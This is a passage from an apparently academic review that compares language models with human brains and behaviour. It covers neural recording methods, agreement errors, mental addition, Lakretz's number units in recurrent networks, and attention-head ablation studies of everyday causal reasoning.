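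| MEG | Magnetic fields outside the head | Milliseconds, about a centimetre at best | None |
| Implanted electrodes | Electrical activity near each contact | Milliseconds, one neuron to hundreds of thousands | None from recording alone |
| Lesions | Abilities that people lose after brain damage | Often centimetres, and usually permanent | Whether a region is necessary |
| Stimulation | What changes when a current or magnetic pulse disturbs a region | Millimetres to centimetres, up to a few seconds | Whether a region is necessary at that moment |

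Experiments on response times and eye movements give causal evidence about how the input affects behavior. If an experimenter changes one word and people read the sentence more slowly, the change caused the delay. But the experimenter still has to guess which mental process produced the delay. A reader may look at a word for a long time because it is rare, or because an earlier part of the sentence has stopped making sense.

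Brain recordings give more direct evidence about the mechanism, but they lack detail. In one fMRI data set that *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* describes, the scanner took an image every two seconds while five people listened to stories. At a normal speaking rate, each image covers about five words, and the change in blood flow after a single word lasts longer than two seconds. A language model, by contrast, has separate activations for each word at every layer.

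MEG is fast enough to follow single words. *Prediction, syntax and semantic grounding in the brain and large language models* reports that combined MEG and scalp-electrode recordings from 29 people listening to an audiobook showed activity before nouns began. However, different patterns of activity inside the head can produce the same magnetic field outside it, so researchers can tell when activity occurred much more precisely than where.

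Electrodes on the surface of the brain are fairly precise in both respects. In *Shared and language-specific phonological processing in the human temporal lobe*, the contacts were 4 millimetres apart, and each picked up signals from tens to hundreds of thousands of neurons. Only much finer electrodes can separate individual cells. *Linguistics and human brain* calls such recordings the most direct access to neural activity, but they remain rare in language research and usually cover very little of the brain.

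### Recordings from single neurons

Cai, Kfir and colleagues recorded single neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes while people held ordinary conversations (*Mapping the neuronal building blocks of human language with language models*, 2026). The eight participants already had electrodes to monitor their epilepsy (NIH, *Researchers discover single-cell brain activity that underlies human speech*, 2026), and the recordings covered 579 neurons (Mass General Brigham, *Researchers Find Individual Neurons That Capture the Building Blocks of Human Speech*). Some neurons tracked parts of speech or the grammatical relations between words, and others tracked the larger structure of the sentence. Activity just before a person spoke predicted many properties of what they were about to say.

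Cai and colleagues also found that single neurons carried different information from the summed electrical signal around them. Most studies that compare models with brains use summed signals of some kind. A model could therefore match those signals well and still differ from the cells that produce them.

The team used language models to label the properties of each word, so a neuron whose activity tracks a label carries information that a model can also compute, but the neuron and the model may represent it in different formats. The team also didn't disturb the neurons to see whether the patients' speech changed, so the study doesn't show whether the brain uses this information to produce speech.

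Recordings in other experiments are of a similar size. The Transmitter describes one in which eight people listened to 110 sentences while probes recorded 685 neurons, more than 60 per cent of which responded to features of speech. Kutter, Boström and colleagues (2022) found neurons that distinguished addition from subtraction, whatever the notation. Their study had nine participants, according to Innovations Report's *“Math neurons” identified in the brain*. The same neurons in the hippocampus stayed active while a person kept the operation in mind, but in the neighbouring parahippocampal cortex the pattern that distinguished the operations changed from moment to moment. A single brain may therefore hold the same information in two codes at once.

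Recordings from single neurons also complicate the idea of a compressed number line. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*, recorded neurons in patients who were judging numbers and found separate mechanisms for small and large ones, with a boundary near 4. A model with one smooth number line from 1 to 99 might therefore match people on 47 and 52 but not on 2 and 3.

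### Lesions and stimulation

Brain damage provides causal evidence, but the damage from strokes and tumours doesn't line up with the components a theory proposes, and the rest of the brain may reorganise afterwards. Researchers can still compare patterns of failure, as *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026) does with language models and people who have lost some of their language to brain damage.

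Electrical stimulation during surgery is reversible and more precise. The surgeon applies a small current to one site after another while an awake patient names pictures. Surgeons have traditionally concluded that a site is not involved in naming if the current causes no errors there. By that standard, 129 of 186 patients in an earlier study had no naming site in the exposed part of the temporal lobe, although psychologists normally regard this lobe as important for language.

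Belkhir, Garcea and colleagues (2026), in *Causal parametric language mapping with electrical stimulation during awake neurosurgery*, show why the absence of errors is weak evidence. Across 2,236 naming trials, 19 patients made errors on 14.1 per cent of trials with stimulation and 7.7 per cent without. Stimulation also slowed their correct answers, especially at sites close to one where it had caused an error. The surgeons' standard did not detect this slowing.

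The current should have little effect if it arrives after a region has finished its part of the task. Belkhir and colleagues also predict that when a process can handle only one thing at a time, as in articulating speech sounds, 100 milliseconds of extra stimulation will delay the answer by 100 milliseconds. The delay should be shorter for processes that run in parallel, such as finding a word's meaning. Such predictions concern the order and organisation of processing, so they could be compared with the order of steps in a model's circuit.

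The current from electrical stimulation spreads through nearby tissue and along nerve fibres and, like magnetic pulses, it resembles ablation more than patching. The most complete causal evidence so far, from Silva, Leonard and colleagues (2026) in *A neural code for generative speech production in human Wernicke's area*, has the same limit. They combined recordings, stimulation and lesions to identify a small region that becomes active before speech, is necessary for producing it, and encodes features of whole upcoming words. This is like having a successful probe and a successful ablation for the same part of a model. It doesn't show what the person would say if the code for one word were replaced with the code for another.

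*Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) suggests that comparable effects from disturbing models and brains would indicate equivalent algorithms. This is too optimistic at the present level of precision, because disturbing a brain region and removing an attention head could both impair naming even if the two systems name things in quite different ways. The argument would be stronger if the two disturbances produced the same unusual errors on the same items.

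### Two explanations of an agreement error

People often say or write sentences like "The key to the cabinets are on the table", and readers often fail to notice the mistake. In 1991, Kathryn Bock and Carol Miller led people to make such errors in the laboratory by asking them to complete openings like "The key to the cabinets". Psycholinguists have studied these errors ever since but still disagree about what causes them.

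On the retrieval account, the reader stores the number of "key" correctly, and the verb then prompts a search of memory for a matching noun. With "are", the search cues are roughly "subject" and "plural". "Key" matches the first and "cabinets" the second, so the search sometimes finds "cabinets" and the verb seems fine. On the distortion account, the error occurs before the verb, when the plural "cabinets" affects the stored number of the whole phrase, so the reader sometimes treats the subject as plural.

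| Sentence | Retrieval account | Distortion account |
|---|---|---|
| The key to the cabinets are | Readers sometimes miss the error | Readers sometimes miss the error |
| The key to the cabinets is | "Key" matches both cues, so there is no extra difficulty | The subject sometimes seems plural, so the correct verb seems wrong |

The second sentence should therefore distinguish the two accounts. In 2009, Matthew Wagers and colleagues found that a plural such as "cabinets" made people less likely to slow down at a wrong verb but did not make them slow down at a correct one, as the retrieval account predicts. In 2019, Christopher Hammerly and colleagues argued that people who judge sentences are biased towards answering "grammatical", and that this bias hides their mistakes on correct sentences. When the team reduced the bias, plurals also led people to reject correct sentences. This supports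 the distortion account, though it is less clear how a bias in explicit judgements would explain reading times. In 2023, Himanshu Yadav and colleagues reported that a model with both retrieval and distortion fitted reading data better than one with retrieval alone.

The dispute affects what we can conclude from a circuit. Suppose a language model keeps the grammatical number of "key" intact, but an attention head at the verb sometimes retrieves the number of "cabinets" instead. This would match the retrieval account. If the number were already wrong at the end of "the key to the cabinets", the model would match the distortion account. A researcher could describe either result as human-like, and in either case the model might make errors on the same sentences as people.

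### How people add

Psychologists agree more about mental addition, including that people use more than one method. Adults remember the answers to some sums and calculate others. The triple-code model, which distinguishes number words, digits and magnitudes, includes both methods. *Impaired Arithmetic Fact Retrieval in an Adult with Developmental Dyscalculia* describes a version in which the angular gyrus supports verbal knowledge of sums, while regions higher in the parietal lobe represent quantity.

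Brain imaging provides some evidence for this division. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes an fMRI study of 28 adults. The angular gyrus was most active for problems that people said they had answered from memory, and a wider network was active for those they said they had calculated. These reports may be unreliable, like other explanations people give of their own behaviour, but the scans would probably not differ in this way if the reports were meaningless.

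The same person uses different methods for different problems. Jo-Anne LeFevre and colleagues found in 1996 that university students reported remembering the answer on only about 70 per cent of single-digit additions. On the rest, they reported counting or using a related sum, such as 8 + 8 for 8 + 9. Researchers also disagree about whether people really remember all the answers they report remembering. Pierre Barrouillet and Catherine Thevenot found in 2013 that response times for very small sums rose steadily with the size of the numbers, and argued that people may be counting so quickly that they mistake it for remembering. Others think response times rise because the answers to larger sums are harder to retrieve from memory.

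Averaging over people can produce a method that nobody uses. Suppose Ana remembers every answer and always takes 0.9 seconds, while Ben counts up from the larger number and takes an extra 0.3 seconds for each step.

| Sum | Ana | Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 + 2 | 0.9 s | 1.5 s | 1.2 s |
| 9 + 5 | 0.9 s | 2.4 s | 1.65 s |

The averages rise by 0.15 seconds per step. A model whose effort increased at this rate would fit the human average perfectly but match neither person.

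In 1987, Robert Siegler averaged children's times over all the sums they had solved, and the results fitted a well-known theory that children add by counting up from the larger number. But when he classified each attempt separately, with the help of the children's own reports, they had used this method only 36 per cent of the time.

People also vary in speed and accuracy. In *Temporal order of activations and interactions during arithmetic calculations*, 20 patients with implanted electrodes judged whether equations such as "8 − 3 + 2 = 6" were correct. Their accuracy ranged from 47 to 96 per cent, and their average response times from 0.6 to 2.1 seconds. Some of this variation may come from epilepsy and its treatment, but it is too large to ignore when comparing people with a model.

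### Several mechanisms for one task

Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different mechanisms can do the same job. In 2004, Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated a small network of neurons that controls a rhythm in the stomachs of lobsters and crabs. They tried more than 20 million combinations of cell properties and connection strengths. About 450,000 produced a rhythm within the range found in real animals, including networks with very different connections.

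Mental addition shows degeneracy within one person. Someone who remembers that 8 + 9 is 17 can usually also work it out as 8 + 8 + 1. If an injury destroyed the memory, the person would still give the right answer, perhaps more slowly. Researchers who measured only accuracy might conclude that the damaged region had nothing to do with addition, and ablation studies of language models have the same problem.

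Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, argue that language models contain many parallel mechanisms, and that several combinations of them may each be sufficient for a task. They warn against inferring from one good answer that a single competent mechanism produces all related answers. They accept that human minds may also contain many mechanisms, but they think the inference works in practice for people because related abilities usually occur together. For example, someone who can explain a method can normally apply it.

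This is a reasonable defence of how we judge people's understanding, but it doesn't show that people have one mechanism per task. Abilities can occur together because the same schooling taught them all. And in arithmetic they don't always occur together, since a person may have trouble remembering sums and still know how to calculate.

"The human representation" of a task could therefore mean several things. It could be a representation that all competent adults share, a set of alternatives that each count as human, or whatever a particular group uses on a particular kind of problem, such as adults who add 36 and 59 by calculating. The last is the easiest to test. People usually seem to mean the first, but for addition a shared representation probably doesn't exist except in a very coarse description.

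Differences between a model and people can be judged against the differences among people. Suppose that two adults' response times on the same set of sums correlate at 0.5 on average, while one adult's times on two different days correlate at 0.8. The gap suggests that people really differ, since noise would affect both comparisons. A model that correlates with the adults at 0.5 is about as close to them as they are to each other, so it doesn't need to reach 0.8.

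If people fall into groups, as Ana and Ben do, researchers should compare the model with each group instead of the average. The more people vary, the easier it is for a model to fall within the human range. A model with 70 per cent accuracy would be well inside the range of the 20 patients who judged equations, but so would almost any moderately competent system. Comparing a model with the human range is most useful where people agree closely, because a model can then clearly fail.

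### Neuroscience on a microprocessor

Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether larger and sharper recordings could eventually settle what the human mechanism is. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip that ran early video games. Engineers know exactly how the chip works, so Jonas and Kording could check whether the methods led to the right account.

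"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" studied a chip using far better data than neuroscientists have about the brain. The researchers could record the state of all 3,510 transistors as the chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and they could disable each transistor in turn. Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. The rest affected only one or two games. A transistor that stopped only *Donkey Kong* carries out a simple operation that the other games happened not to need, so it would be misleading to call it a "Donkey Kong transistor".

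Other analyses had similar results. Some transistors switched on and off in step with the screen's brightness, though their function had nothing to do with brightness. A method that reduces many signals to a few did detect the chip's clock and its read-write signal. But none of the methods revealed how the chip processes information in the sense an engineer would mean.

One good reply to this is that brains differ from microprocessors in ways that may make lesions more informative. A brain has regions with specialised functions and tolerates a lot of damage, whereas a chip can fail completely when one transistor does. Another is that the games were poor experiments. To study memory, a psychologist would design tasks that differ in one respect, rather than watch people play three video games. With the chip, one could run a program that only adds two numbers and vary the numbers.

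The replies weaken the analogy but support one of its lessons. Complete recordings were not enough for Jonas and Kording because they did not start from a hypothesis about what the chip computes. Someone who suspected that eight particular circuits held a running total could write a different number into them and check whether the next sum changed accordingly. Causal abstraction uses the same logic to test language models. Recordings from more neurons and more patients would help psychologists rule out theories, but data of the present kind can't replace the theories. No current method can write a chosen number into a person's memory.

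### The 2026 exchange about language models and linguistics

A debate in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* was partly about this gap. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, proposed that language models can serve as model systems for studying language, much as mice do in medicine. In replies published with the article, some researchers doubted that the models reveal much about how people process sentences.

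Resnik (2026), in *Are Language Models Models?*, objected to the assumption that systems that solve the same hard problem will arrive at similar mechanisms. Sharks and dolphins both hunt prey, but sharks detect electric fields and dolphins use echoes. He also pointed out that medical researchers study tumours in mice because mice share cancer-related genetic pathways with people, and influenza in ferrets because ferrets have similar lungs. In both cases, researchers already had solid evidence of a shared mechanism, which they lack for language. Resnik therefore accepts language models as tools, for example to estimate how predictable a word is, but not as models of human cognition.

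*Across the Levels of Analysis* (Nair and Phillips, 2026) compares the current enthusiasm for word probabilities from language models with an episode from the 1960s, when psycholinguists hoped to explain how hard a sentence is by counting the grammatical transformations needed to derive it. That theory had some early success but is now a standard cautionary tale. Word probabilities predict difficulty much better, but they still reduce it to a single number.

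Nair and Phillips also listed cases where model probabilities don't fully capture people's responses. These include sentences that swap who did what to whom, such as "which customer the waitress served" and "which waitress the customer served", and some sentences that sound fine but make no sense on reflection. In a language model, a word's predictability acts through a computation of probabilities, but the same effect in people could have another source.

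Futrell and Mahowald agree in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* that convergence is an empirical question and that researchers must say which level of explanation they mean. But they expect more convergence than Resnik does. He argued that language, unlike object recognition, breaks down into very different subproblems. They replied that people seem to process grammar and meaning largely together. They also answered the shark example by saying that if dolphin scientists suddenly had sharks whose brains they could examine freely, they would learn a lot, even from the differences.

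The shark example is a good argument for studying language models, but it doesn't show that models and people share a mechanism, since the things it compares don't share one. Resnik's point about mice and ferrets is stronger on that narrower question because it identifies the missing evidence. Futrell and Mahowald mention research that connects details of the transformer to theories of working memory in sentence processing. Attention, for example, selects earlier words by how well they match a query, which resembles retrieval by matching cues. But that kind of retrieval is only one side of the dispute about agreement errors.

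They also point out that we won't find "neat and tidy algorithms" in brains either, so we shouldn't dismiss a model because its circuits are approximate. That is fair, but this untidiness makes both sameness and difference harder to establish, because two untidy mechanisms can resemble the same tidy theory while having little else in common.

### What researchers can do without knowing the human mechanism

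The simplest response is to make the claim conditional on a named theory of the human mechanism. "The model produces agreement errors as people do" then becomes "the model produces agreement errors by retrieving the wrong noun, as people do if the retrieval account is right". Researchers can test the claim about the model by intervening on it, while psychologists continue to test the account of people. If the retrieval account has a 60 per cent chance of being right, then even with perfect evidence that the model works by retrieval, the chance that it shares the human mechanism is at most 60 per cent. If the account is wrong, the same evidence would show that the model differs from people.

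Researchers can also use a circuit to design experiments on people. Suppose they found that a model's stored number for "the key to the cabinets" was often wrong before any verb appeared. They could then show people the same words, stop before the verb, and ask whether there was one key or more than one. If people also store the wrong number, they should answer "more than one" more often than after "the key to the cabinet". The simple retrieval account doesn't predict this, because no verb has prompted a search. The question might also prompt a search, so the experimenters would have to word it without a plural cue. A positive result would be better evidence than a match with old data, because the researchers would have made the prediction before collecting the human answers.

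A clear mismatch between a model and a human under comparable conditions can show that they use different representations, even if nobody has a good theory of the human mechanism. *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (2026) reports a possible example in brain activity, though noise or the method of comparison can also cause a poor match with brain recordings.

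A mismatch between a model and people is evidence against a shared representation only if it is larger than the differences among people. Even then, it refutes only the claim that researchers tested. A model that never slows down on larger sums is unlike Ben, who counts, but it could still be like Ana.

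## What have studies found when they combined behaviour and circuits on one task?

Researchers who know how a circuit in a model works can predict which mistakes it will cause, then check whether people make the same ones. Yair Lakretz and his colleagues did this with subject–verb agreement in recurrent networks, the main type of neural language model before transformers. More recently, Zach Studdiford and Gary Lupyan started with behaviour instead. They compared people's and models' answers to questions about everyday events, then looked for the parts of a model that made its answers resemble people's.

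### Two units that store grammatical number

A recurrent network processes a sentence one word at a time and updates the same set of values, called units, after each word. Unlike a transformer, it can't look back at earlier words, so it has to store whatever it will need later. In "The boy near the cars smiles", it must store the fact that "boy" is singular until it reaches the verb.

In 2019, Lakretz and others studied a network of 1,300 units trained to predict the next word in English Wikipedia text. They switched off one unit at a time and checked whether the network still preferred the right form of the verb. Only two units made a large difference when another noun came between subject and verb. Switching off one moved accuracy towards chance for singular subjects, and switching off the other did the same for plural subjects. Agreement between neighbouring words did not suffer, because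 other units also held grammatical number. But those units switched to the number of each new noun, so they couldn't help over longer distances.

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, repeated the search in 20 Italian networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In the network examined most closely, removing the most important unit reduced accuracy from 94 to 75 per cent when a singular noun came between a plural subject and its verb. Across all 20 networks, removing two units was enough, on average, to reduce accuracy on such sentences to chance. The most important unit was positive after a plural subject and negative after a singular one, and stayed that way until the verb, whatever noun came in between. Its outgoing connections also separated singular verbs from plural ones.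 This is good evidence that the unit represents the subject's number, since it carries the information and the network uses it to choose the verb.

The small size of this store suggested that the network would struggle with the inner verb when one subject-verb pair sits inside another. In "The sons that the girl next to the fathers loves avoid the farmer", the inner pair is "girl" and "loves", and the outer pair is "sons" and "avoid". When the network reaches "girl", its long-range units already hold the plural of "sons". Its short-range units can store the singular of "girl", but they switch back to plural at "fathers". Both sets of units therefore favour the incorrect "love" when the inner verb is due. The network should do better on the outer verb, even though that verb is further from its subject.

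### The same sentences in Italian speakers

Lakretz and colleagues then tested whether 61 Italian-speaking psychology students had the same weakness. Each student read 540 sentences, shown one word every half second, and pressed a key when they noticed a mistake. A third of the sentences had a verb with the wrong number, a third were correct, and the rest were fillers that tested for other kinds of mistake. The team counted how often the students missed a wrong verb and how often the network gave the wrong verb form a higher probability than the right one.

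Each sentence had two subject–verb pairs, which either followed one another or were nested. The second or inner pair was either short or long, which made four types of sentence. The results below are for versions in which one subject was singular and the other plural.

| Type | Structure, in translation | Network's errors | People's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successive, short | The son says that the boy loves | Almost none | Few |
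| Successive, long | The son says that the friend next to the boy knows | Almost none | Few |
| Nested, short | The son that the boy observes avoids | More on the inner verb, but under half | More on the inner verb |
| Nested, long | The son that the girl next to the fathers loves avoids | Over half on the inner verb | More on the inner verb, but under half |

When the subjects differed in number, both people and the network had more trouble with the inner verb than with the outer one. The team had predicted the human result from the two units before collecting the human data. Their second prediction failed, because a longer inner pair sharply increased the network's errors but did not make the task significantly harder for people.

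The clearest difference is on the inner verb of the long nested sentences, where people did better than chance and the network did worse than chance. The human result is not very secure, because people's advantage over chance was marginal (p = 0.028) and chance is hard to define here. Someone who reported a mistake at random in 60 per cent of sentences would miss only 40 per cent of the wrong verbs and so appear to beat chance. Lakretz and colleagues also counted false alarms on correct sentences, but could not tell which of the two verbs had caused them.

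Other theories also predict that the inner verb is hard. *What Limits Our Capacity to Process Nested Long-Range Dependencies in Sentence Comprehension?* (Lakretz, Dehaene and King, 2020) describes one without number units, called dependency locality theory. It measures a verb's difficulty by adding up scores for its links to earlier nouns. The score for each link is the number of nouns and verbs after the earlier noun, up to and including the verb. In the long nested example, the inner verb, "loves", scores 5, with 2 for the link to its subject, "girl", and 3 for the link to its object, "son". The outer verb, "avoids", links only to "son" and scores 4. But the theory doesn't explain why people still had more trouble with the inner verb in the short nested sentence, where both verbs score 3, or why it matters whether the subjects differ in number. Theories in which similar nouns interfere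 with each other in memory can explain the effect of number.

The networks also differed from people on simpler sentences. When a single noun separates subject and verb, a plural noun, as in "the key to the cabinets", misleads people more than a singular one. All 20 Italian networks had the opposite bias. The main comparison with people used only sentences with a plural intervening noun, so this difference is easy to overlook.

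Lakretz and colleagues suggest that people and the network may differ only in degree on long nested sentences. The network can keep track of one noun's grammatical number at a time over a long distance, and people may be able to keep track of two. Most people get lost when there are three nested pairs, as in "The dog that the cat that the mouse bit chased ran away". If the suggestion is right, people and the network would still be broadly alike, since both would have a small store dedicated to grammatical number. But the team proposed the larger store for people only after seeing the results, so the idea needs a separate test.

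### How transformers changed the comparison

Transformers also get some of these sentences wrong, even though they can look back at any earlier word. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested six English transformers (four sizes of GPT-2 and two of RoBERTa). With one exception, the models did almost perfectly on short nested sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are". Adding three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are", made all six choose the wrong inner verb more than half the time. They still did better than chance on the outer verb.

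This weakens the argument from the two units. Ablation had already identified a mechanism that explained the recurrent network's failure, but these transformers failed on the same verb and nobody had found such units in them. A crude rule could also produce the failure. "Keys" and "cabinets" are plural and only "man" is singular, so a system that followed the majority of the nouns would choose "hold". An error on this verb is therefore weak evidence about the mechanism behind it.

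The Italian students also had practice on 40 sentences and feedback after every trial, while the transformers had no instructions or examples. In 2024, Andrew Lampinen gave two versions of the model Chinchilla a prompt with two example sentences. Lappin reports that the smaller version, with 7 billion parameters, then did at least as well as people and beat them on the more complex sentences. The larger version, with 70 billion, beat people on almost all the nested structures. Both improved further with eight examples. Lampinen notes that two examples contain less information than the instructions people received in earlier experiments. However, even the smaller Chinchilla is several times the size of the largest GPT-2, so part of the improvement may come from scale.

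The finding about the recurrent network still holds, because its failure follows from how it stores grammatical number and not just from a lack of instructions. But the finding can't be generalised to language models as a whole. The larger transformers differ from people in the opposite direction, making fewer errors than people do. Lappin attributes this to memory, since a transformer keeps access to all the earlier words in a sentence, while people lose track as the distance and the depth of nesting increase. If that is right, transformers and people probably do differ in mechanism.

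### Everyday reasoning in 142 people and 46 models

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, chose a task on which people make many mistakes. In one prompt, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the reader has to say whether the painting is now north or south of Ali. Turning around doesn't move the painting, so it is still north. The study used 433 prompts in 11 categories, some about outcomes and others about causes. Each of the 142 participants answered 55 prompts, giving about 18 responses per prompt.

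People were right 71 per cent of the time. They scored 64 per cent on compass directions when the landmark was distant, such as Milwaukee, and 58 per cent when it was nearby, such as a painting. They scored 92 per cent when an action changed an object's state and 79 per cent when it did not.

Of the 46 models, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 12B fitted the human data best, though it was right only 61 per cent of the time. Studdiford and Lupyan averaged its preference for the right answer within each of the 22 combinations of category and question type. These averages correlated at 0.89 with people's accuracy.

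This correlation is between averages and comes from the best-fitting of many models, so the finer tests are more informative. Across the 42 open-weight models, prompts that were harder for the models also tended to be harder for people, even within a category and after allowing for how predictable the wording was. For 15 of the 22 combinations, Gemma's answers matched an individual's answers about as well as the average person's did. But each combination has only about 20 prompts, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

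Careless answering probably doesn't explain people's errors. Studdiford and Lupyan tested a second group of 70 people and repeated questions that each person had got wrong. Accuracy on the two occasions correlated at 0.60, and people often defended their wrong answers in writing. The researchers also report that an error on the first occasion made an error on the second 3.84 times as likely. That figure is hard to interpret because it requires a comparison with questions that people first got right, and the researchers describe repeating only the ones they got wrong. They also checked whether some participants were chatbots, which would have created a false match, and found no separate cluster of participants whose answers were unusually close to a model's.

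Some answers scored as errors may not be errors. In one prompt, a bowling ball is close to Ali, and Ali throws it. The answer scored as correct is that the ball is still close to Ali, presumably because it is heavy, but only about 10 per cent of people chose that answer.

Another set of prompts varied a single noun that was not supposed to affect the answer. In one story, some coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove. Asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder, 79 per cent of people correctly chose colder. When "stew" replaced "coffee", fewer than 1 per cent did. Gemma's answers also varied with the noun, and across 96 such prompts they correlated at 0.40 with people's accuracy.

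Studdiford and Lupyan regard these differences as a sign of pattern matching, in which people respond to the whole familiar situation instead of applying a general rule about heat. But readers may also assume that a story mentions the stove for a reason. People drink coffee at a table and cook stew on a stove, so a reader might infer that Ali is about to heat the stew. Someone with a good causal model would then answer differently for the two nouns because they had assumed different unstated facts. Experimenters could test this by adding that the coffee or stew is already hot and that nobody moves it. If people still answered differently for the two, the pattern-matching account would be more convincing.

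### Removing the heads that respond to content

To find out what made the models resemble people, Studdiford and Lupyan wrote six variants of each prompt. Three changed a detail that should not affect the answer, and three changed the relation that determines it.

| First sentence | What changed | Right answer after Ali turns around |
|---|---|---|
| The painting is North of Ali | (original) | North of |
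| The mountain is North of Ali | Content | North of |
| The painting is South of Ali | Abstract relation | South of |

They then used activation patching to insert one attention head's activity on a variant into the model's processing of the original. They called the head content-sensitive if swapping "painting" for "mountain" changed the model's preference more than swapping "North" for "South" did, and abstraction-sensitive if the reverse was true. For most of this work, they estimated the effects from each head's direct contribution to the output, after checking that such estimates agreed well with actual ablations.

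Finally, they switched off increasing numbers of heads of each kind and measured how well the model's preferences still correlated with people's accuracy. In Gemma, the correlation was about 0.2 lower after they switched off content-sensitive heads than after they switched off the same number of abstraction-sensitive or random heads. Averaged over 15 models, the gap was smaller but in the same direction. On the prompts that varied only a noun, Gemma's correlation was 0.45 lower than with abstraction-sensitive heads switched off and 0.61 lower than with random heads switched off.

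Removing these heads might just damage the model in general. Comparing the effect on accuracy with the effect on how well the model matches people can help check this. The table shows how removing content-sensitive heads differed from removing random ones. Accuracy here means how strongly the model prefers the right answer, in log-odds.

| | Correlation with people | Preference for the right answer |
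|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.21 lower | 0.65 higher |
| Average of 15 models | 0.12 lower | 0.26 lower |

In Gemma, removing random heads reduced accuracy more than removing content-sensitive heads did, but it reduced the match with people less. General damage therefore can't explain why the match fell so much when the content-sensitive heads were removed. On average across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced both accuracy and the match more than removing random heads did, so the fall in the match could partly be a side effect of the fall in accuracy. The evidence for a specific effect is much stronger in Gemma than in models generally.

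The random heads were also an imperfect control because they could come from any layer. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, and switching off an early head disturbs the input to every later layer. A fairer comparison would pair each content-sensitive head with a random head from the same layer, and would replace each head's activity with its average instead of zero.

Part of the effect also follows from how the researchers chose the heads. Content-sensitive heads make the model's answers vary with details such as the noun. Without them, the answers should vary less from noun to noun, while people's answers vary as much as before, so the correlation will tend to fall. The experiment does show that the model's answers had varied in roughly the same direction as people's, which need not have been the case.

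Removing the abstraction-sensitive heads harmed Gemma's accuracy less than removing random heads did. Yet the right answer changes when "North" becomes "South", so a model that answers both versions correctly must use that word somewhere. Other heads may have compensated for the loss, or the sorting may have missed the heads that use the word. Either way, the small effect is only weak evidence that the model makes little use of abstract relations.

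### What the heads reveal about people

The subtitle of Studdiford and Lupyan's paper refers to "shared mechanisms", but all the paper's direct evidence about mechanisms comes from models. For people, the researchers had only behaviour: choices, response times and written justifications. They infer that people probably rely on content-sensitive processing too, because people and models make similar errors and content-sensitive heads in the models produce much of that similarity.

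Studdiford and Lupyan accept that they can't examine human representations directly. They argue that people's errors are too consistent, and too easy to predict from models, to dismiss as lapses of attention. This is a good answer to the objection that the errors are noise, but people could still make the same consistent errors by another process, such as filling in unstated facts. Anderson's point about mimicry therefore still applies to the human side of the comparison, however much researchers learn about the model.

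They also don't claim that people lack abstract causal models. They point out that someone who thinks a painting north of them is now to the south can stop and see the mistake. They claim that people and models both rely heavily on content when they make everyday causal judgements, and the evidence for that broad claim is reasonably good. But many different mechanisms are sensitive to content, including any that draws on memories of similar situations, so the claim is much weaker than the claim that people and Gemma use the same representation of north or of a hot stove.

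The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90 per cent correct) and GPT-5.2 (87 per cent), matched people less closely because they avoided mistakes that people often make. Studdiford and Lupyan did not examine these models' internal mechanisms, but they suggest that the models also match patterns and have learned to form abstractions better suited to the task, possibly through more sophisticated post-training. If so, systems that match patterns may or may not make human errors, so pattern matching alone can't explain why people and weaker models make them.

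The length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is better evidence of a remaining similarity to people. The model wrote more before answering prompts that people more often got wrong, although it usually got those prompts right. This difference in length remained after the researchers controlled for category, question type and the preferences of another Gemma model. As with the recurrent network, the weaker system matched people's errors better, but here a graded measure, reasoning length, still showed some of the human pattern in a stronger system.

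### Comparing whole domains instead of single tasks

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, ask more broadly whether language models divide up their work as the brain does. Neuroscientists have linked language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and reasoning about other people to four largely separate brain networks. Han and colleagues tested whether tasks that should rely on the same brain network also rely on the same neurons in a model. A neuron here is a single unit in the feed-forward part of a layer.

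Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues took a first step in 2025 by applying to language models a test that neuroscientists use to locate the brain's language network. The test compares responses to sentences with responses to strings of made-up words. They found language-selective units in the models and showed that these units have a causal role in language tasks. According to Han and colleagues, the same approach gave mixed results for reasoning.

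Han and colleagues used 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Each problem came with a slightly altered version that had a different answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each neuron's importance with the formula

importance = (activation on the original − activation on the altered version) × gradient,

where the gradient is how strongly the model's preference between the two answers responds to a small change in that neuron. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it distinguishes the two versions and also affects the answer. The team kept the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task. These sets overlapped by 12.9 per cent on average for tasks in the same domain, and by 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains.

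The gradient gives only an approximation, so the team also intervened directly. They took the neurons that mattered for one task, ran the model on a problem from another task, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from an altered version of the problem. They then measured how much accuracy on the second task fell.

| Source of the neurons | Tasks | Fall on other tasks in the same domain | Fall on tasks in other domains |
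|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

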